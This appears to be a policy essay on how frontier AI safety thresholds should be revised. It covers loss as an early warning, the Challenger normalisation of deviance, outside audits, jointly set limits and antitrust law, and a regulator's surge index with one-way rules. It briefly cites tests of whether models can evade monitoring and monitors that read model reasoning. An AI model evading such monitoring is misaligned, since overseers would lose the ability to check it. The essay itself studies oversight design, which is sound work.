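Loss is therefore mainly useful as an early warning. A record low loss is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before training it further, even if nobody knows what to look for. Models with a high loss should still be tested, because reinforcement learning might make them dangerous. Loss also can't replace tests of particular abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which level of loss.

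Mowshowitz quotes that remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He thinks every frontier developer should publish its models' loss, even if outsiders can at first compare only models from the same company. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to base limits on.

A limit shared by several companies needs more than that, however. OpenAI's figures are around 0.76 and Anthropic's around 0.24, but each company used its own data and units, so the gap says nothing about whose models are better. Even on the same text, models that split it into different tokens get different results. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are:

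800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8

800 ÷ 800 = 1.0

Dividing by the number of characters would fix this. The companies would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and an outsider would have to keep it secret.

Deciding how far apart to set the limits would also be hard. Text is never fully predictable, so loss has a minimum, which nobody knows. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach that minimum. If the minimum on OpenAI's code is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.72 closes 15% of the remaining gap, but if it is 0.66, the same step closes 40%. Limits at equal intervals of loss might therefore allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

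Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three measures: the capability of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is better than using loss alone, but outsiders would struggle to check part of it. Anthropic's index relies on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, according to *Epoch AI*, a guide to that organisation's work, so an outside body would have to run a common version. Kaplan doesn't seem to have picked the measure that suits his company. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the index and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, so a cap on that score would probably restrict Anthropic first, although Anthropic tested its own model under more favourable conditions.

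### Challenger and the case against self-revision

The developer knows its models best and can change a threshold quickly. The usual objection to letting it do so is that it profits from loosening the threshold. People can also loosen a limit step by step without meaning to take a greater risk.

The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings that sealed it failed in the cold. The engineers had designed the joint to keep the gas from doing any damage to the rings. When they found erosion on a ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they studied it, concluded that the joint would still seal, and accepted the erosion.

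Later flights had worse damage. Soot got past some of the first rings. In 1985 one of them failed to seal, and the backup ring behind it eroded too. NASA then imposed a formal launch constraint but waived it for every later flight. The engineers at one point claimed a safety factor of three, because a test ring had sealed until the cut in it was three times as deep as the worst erosion so far. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

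The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers and engineers had mostly followed the rules. They reviewed the damage before each flight, but compared it with damage they had already accepted, and each decision made the next one easier to justify. Each flight without an accident also seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable, but 24 successful flights rule out only a failure rate above about 12%, at 95% confidence.

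AI companies could drift in the same way. A team that sees a model exceed a warning score can explain why the result is less worrying than it looks, release the model, and treat the absence of a disaster as evidence that the next, higher-scoring model is safe. Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research five times, mostly upwards, and has given a reason each time. Past releases are weaker evidence of safety for AI than past flights were for the shuttle, because the next model can do things the last one could not.

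One remedy is to compare each proposed change with the original reason for the limit as well as the limit's latest version. A reviewer doing this in 1985 would have asked why the rings were eroding at all, instead of whether they had eroded more than last time.

### What outside evaluators would need

Defenders of self-revision reply, with some justification, that outsiders know too little and take too long. In September 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on its index, higher than any model it had released by early December. A regulator that tested only released models would have been at least two months behind. METR's investigation at Anthropic, with access to staff and internal data, took 11 weeks, long enough for time horizons to grow about 1.7-fold if they double every three and a half months.

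The Challenger case partly supports this reply, since the people who understood the danger best were insiders. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had launched. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers withdrew the advice. The engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although the usual practice was to prove it safe. So outside reviewers need access to the developer's own experts, including those who disagree with its managers.

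Brundage and colleagues propose audits based on this kind of access. Auditors would interview staff and examine models' internal workings, training processes and records of decisions. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

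Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could test internal models that are already speeding up research but may never be released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested that developers wait a number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. A few days would be enough for tests that evaluators had prepared in advance, but not for an investigation like METR's.

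Access alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, so the auditing paper calls for standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. Evaluators also can't stop a company that ignores them unless a contract or law gives them that power. For now, they are better suited to checking a proposed revision than to making it.

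### Limits that developers set together

Limits that companies set jointly would address the fear that a careful developer will lose to a careless one. They would also make it harder for one company to loosen its rules quietly, because its competitors would have a reason to object. But the companies share an interest in not slowing down too much, so they may all prefer a lenient limit.

They would first have to make their thresholds comparable. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it, which would leave each company free to be stricter. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the common unit would be expected harm:

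expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose that without AI, criminals attempt a certain attack 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. Expected harm is $100 million a year. If a public model raises attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. The method then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. If releasing it only to vetted users created a fifth as much exposure as a public release, the model would add $25 million. A common limit of $100 million would require more safeguards for the public release but not for the restricted one.

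The method gives a different kind of answer for each danger. For cyberattacks, the researchers could build a numerical model, but many of its inputs are their own illustrative guesses, and the estimate of current worldwide damage ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to defend any number. For AI research, they propose measuring whether a model breaks the existing trend in AI progress, without estimating harm. A common threshold for biology might therefore have to remain a written description for now, with an agreed procedure for judging it.

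Competition law is another obstacle. The US Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to build better products could be such an agreement. A safety motive may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional body's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable.

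European regulators have also punished companies for jointly holding back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A court might well treat an agreement to limit AI differently, because it would be meant to protect the public, whereas the carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier than they could have been. But AI companies would still be taking a legal risk, and sharing data on unreleased models could add to it.

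Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as limits that each company would adopt individually. This is legally safer than a signed agreement, though a court can sometimes infer an agreement from how companies behave. It is also a weaker promise, since any company could withdraw on its own. Altman has linked the proposal to a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to develop safety standards, but government encouragement doesn't by itself exempt companies from antitrust law. A statute could require the limits or exempt agreements on them.

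### What a regulator could add

OpenAI itself wants a statute. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on capability and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He acknowledged that frontier laboratories today "largely set their own rules". OpenAI also supported two California bills on independent AI assessors and auditors, and promised to work on voluntary standards until Congress acts.

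A regulator can bind every developer in its territory, including those that would never join a voluntary agreement, and it doesn't earn more when a limit rises. It can also require a developer to justify an increase in advance, as reactor owners must. How fast it could act depends on its powers. The European Commission can change its compute threshold itself, while California's officials can only recommend a change.

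Governments have fewer AI experts than AI companies do and may change their priorities after an election. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adds that an agency with access to developers' secrets could misuse them for surveillance or to punish companies that have fallen out of favour. He proposes limits on how the agency uses this information, court review, and an oversight board that includes developers and civil society. Some of these protections would slow the agency down, which is a reason to let it delegate routine measurements to evaluators inside the companies.

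### A formula that tightens when AI surges

An automatic formula can revise a threshold without a meeting. Mehta bases one on bank rules introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, which can require banks to hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. The international standard compares credit with the size of the economy. The suggested extra capital requirement starts to rise from zero when that ratio is 2 percentage points above its long-term trend, and reaches 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the ratio is 10 points above trend.

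For AI, Mehta starts with a score for each model:

compute at risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1. The most autonomous system so far gets a 1 for autonomy, and the most widely used gets a 1 for reach. His Capability Surge Index measures how fast the combined scores of the most important developers have changed over a recent period of a few weeks to a few quarters. The regulator would also consider how fast scores on standard tests of AI agents are rising, and whether models have crossed danger thresholds set in advance. When the index rose, developers would have to isolate models more strictly, limit their tools, slow down deployment or pay for more independent tests. When progress slowed, the rules would relax.

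Suppose two developers each have a model with an effective compute of 10 units and a reach of 0.5. One model has an autonomy of 1 and the other 0.8:

10 × 1 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 9

If both developers double their effective compute in a quarter, the total doubles to 18 and the index signals a surge. But suppose that compute stays the same and the first developer makes its model twice as autonomous. That model still gets a 1, because it is still the most autonomous, while the other drops from 0.8 to 0.4:

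10 × 1 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 7

The total falls by 22% even though AI has become more autonomous. The tests of AI agents might detect the change, but the main part of the index would move in the wrong direction. Mehta chose a relative scale so that it would move with the frontier, but measuring autonomy and reach against their levels on a fixed date would be safer.

Mehta also doesn't say exactly how to combine the formula's three inputs or at what level to tighten the rules. He wants the regulator to respond publicly to the index but make the final decision itself. That is sensible while the measurements are so uncertain, and a regulator that ignores a rising index would at least have to explain why.

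Developers could choose values for autonomy and reach that make their systems look safer, as banks did when they used their own models to estimate how risky their assets were. Regulators now limit how far a bank's own estimate can fall below a standard one. Mehta proposes standard tables and outside audits for AI, but acknowledges that AI has no equivalent of a bank's balance sheet to audit, and that nobody can rescue the system afterwards as a central bank can in a financial crisis.

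### One-way rules and expiry dates

For the most dangerous abilities, loosening a limit too early is usually worse than keeping it too long. This is an argument for one-way rules, which make a limit easy to tighten and hard to loosen. Under the one-way rule in Mehta's proposal, a model that crossed a danger threshold would trigger stricter controls at once, without waiting for the index to catch up, but no single test result could relax them.

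Banks normally get up to a year to build up extra capital, but regulators can lift the requirement immediately in a crisis so that banks keep lending. AI rules should not copy this immediate release, because a dangerous AI model doesn't become safer when its developer is under pressure.

Requiring several parties to approve a looser limit helps only if they can make different mistakes. If a developer, an evaluator and a regulator would each wrongly approve a dangerous change one time in ten, and their errors were independent, all three would approve it one time in a thousand. If the evaluator and the regulator both relied on the developer's tests, all three could approve it close to one time in ten.

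Rules that can only get stricter also leave developers with safeguards that no longer prevent much harm, and people work around them or lose respect for them. Mehta thinks rules that visibly relax in calm periods are more likely to survive a change of government. Developers may also hesitate to tighten a limit when the evidence is weak if they know that loosening it again will take a year.

Expiry dates can reduce that hesitation. A developer or an embedded evaluator could tighten a limit immediately for, say, 60 days, after which the change would lapse unless the regulator confirmed it. For permanent limits, the expiry date should apply to the developer's permission to run a more capable model, rather than to the limit itself. The developer would then have to return with new evidence, and a delay would leave the stricter rule in place. If the limit expired instead, a regulator that missed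 the deadline would leave no limit at all.

The same reasoning applies to audits. A finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. A developer's permission might depend on the model having no internet access and on monitors being able to read its reasoning. The permission would end as soon as the model gained internet access, even if the next review was three months away.

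Under Mehta's sunset clause, the regulator's own powers would expire unless the legislature periodically renewed them. This protects developers and the public from an agency that abuses its position, but it also gives companies a regular chance to lobby for abolishing the agency. The legislature should therefore decide in advance which limits stay in force if it fails to renew those powers in time.
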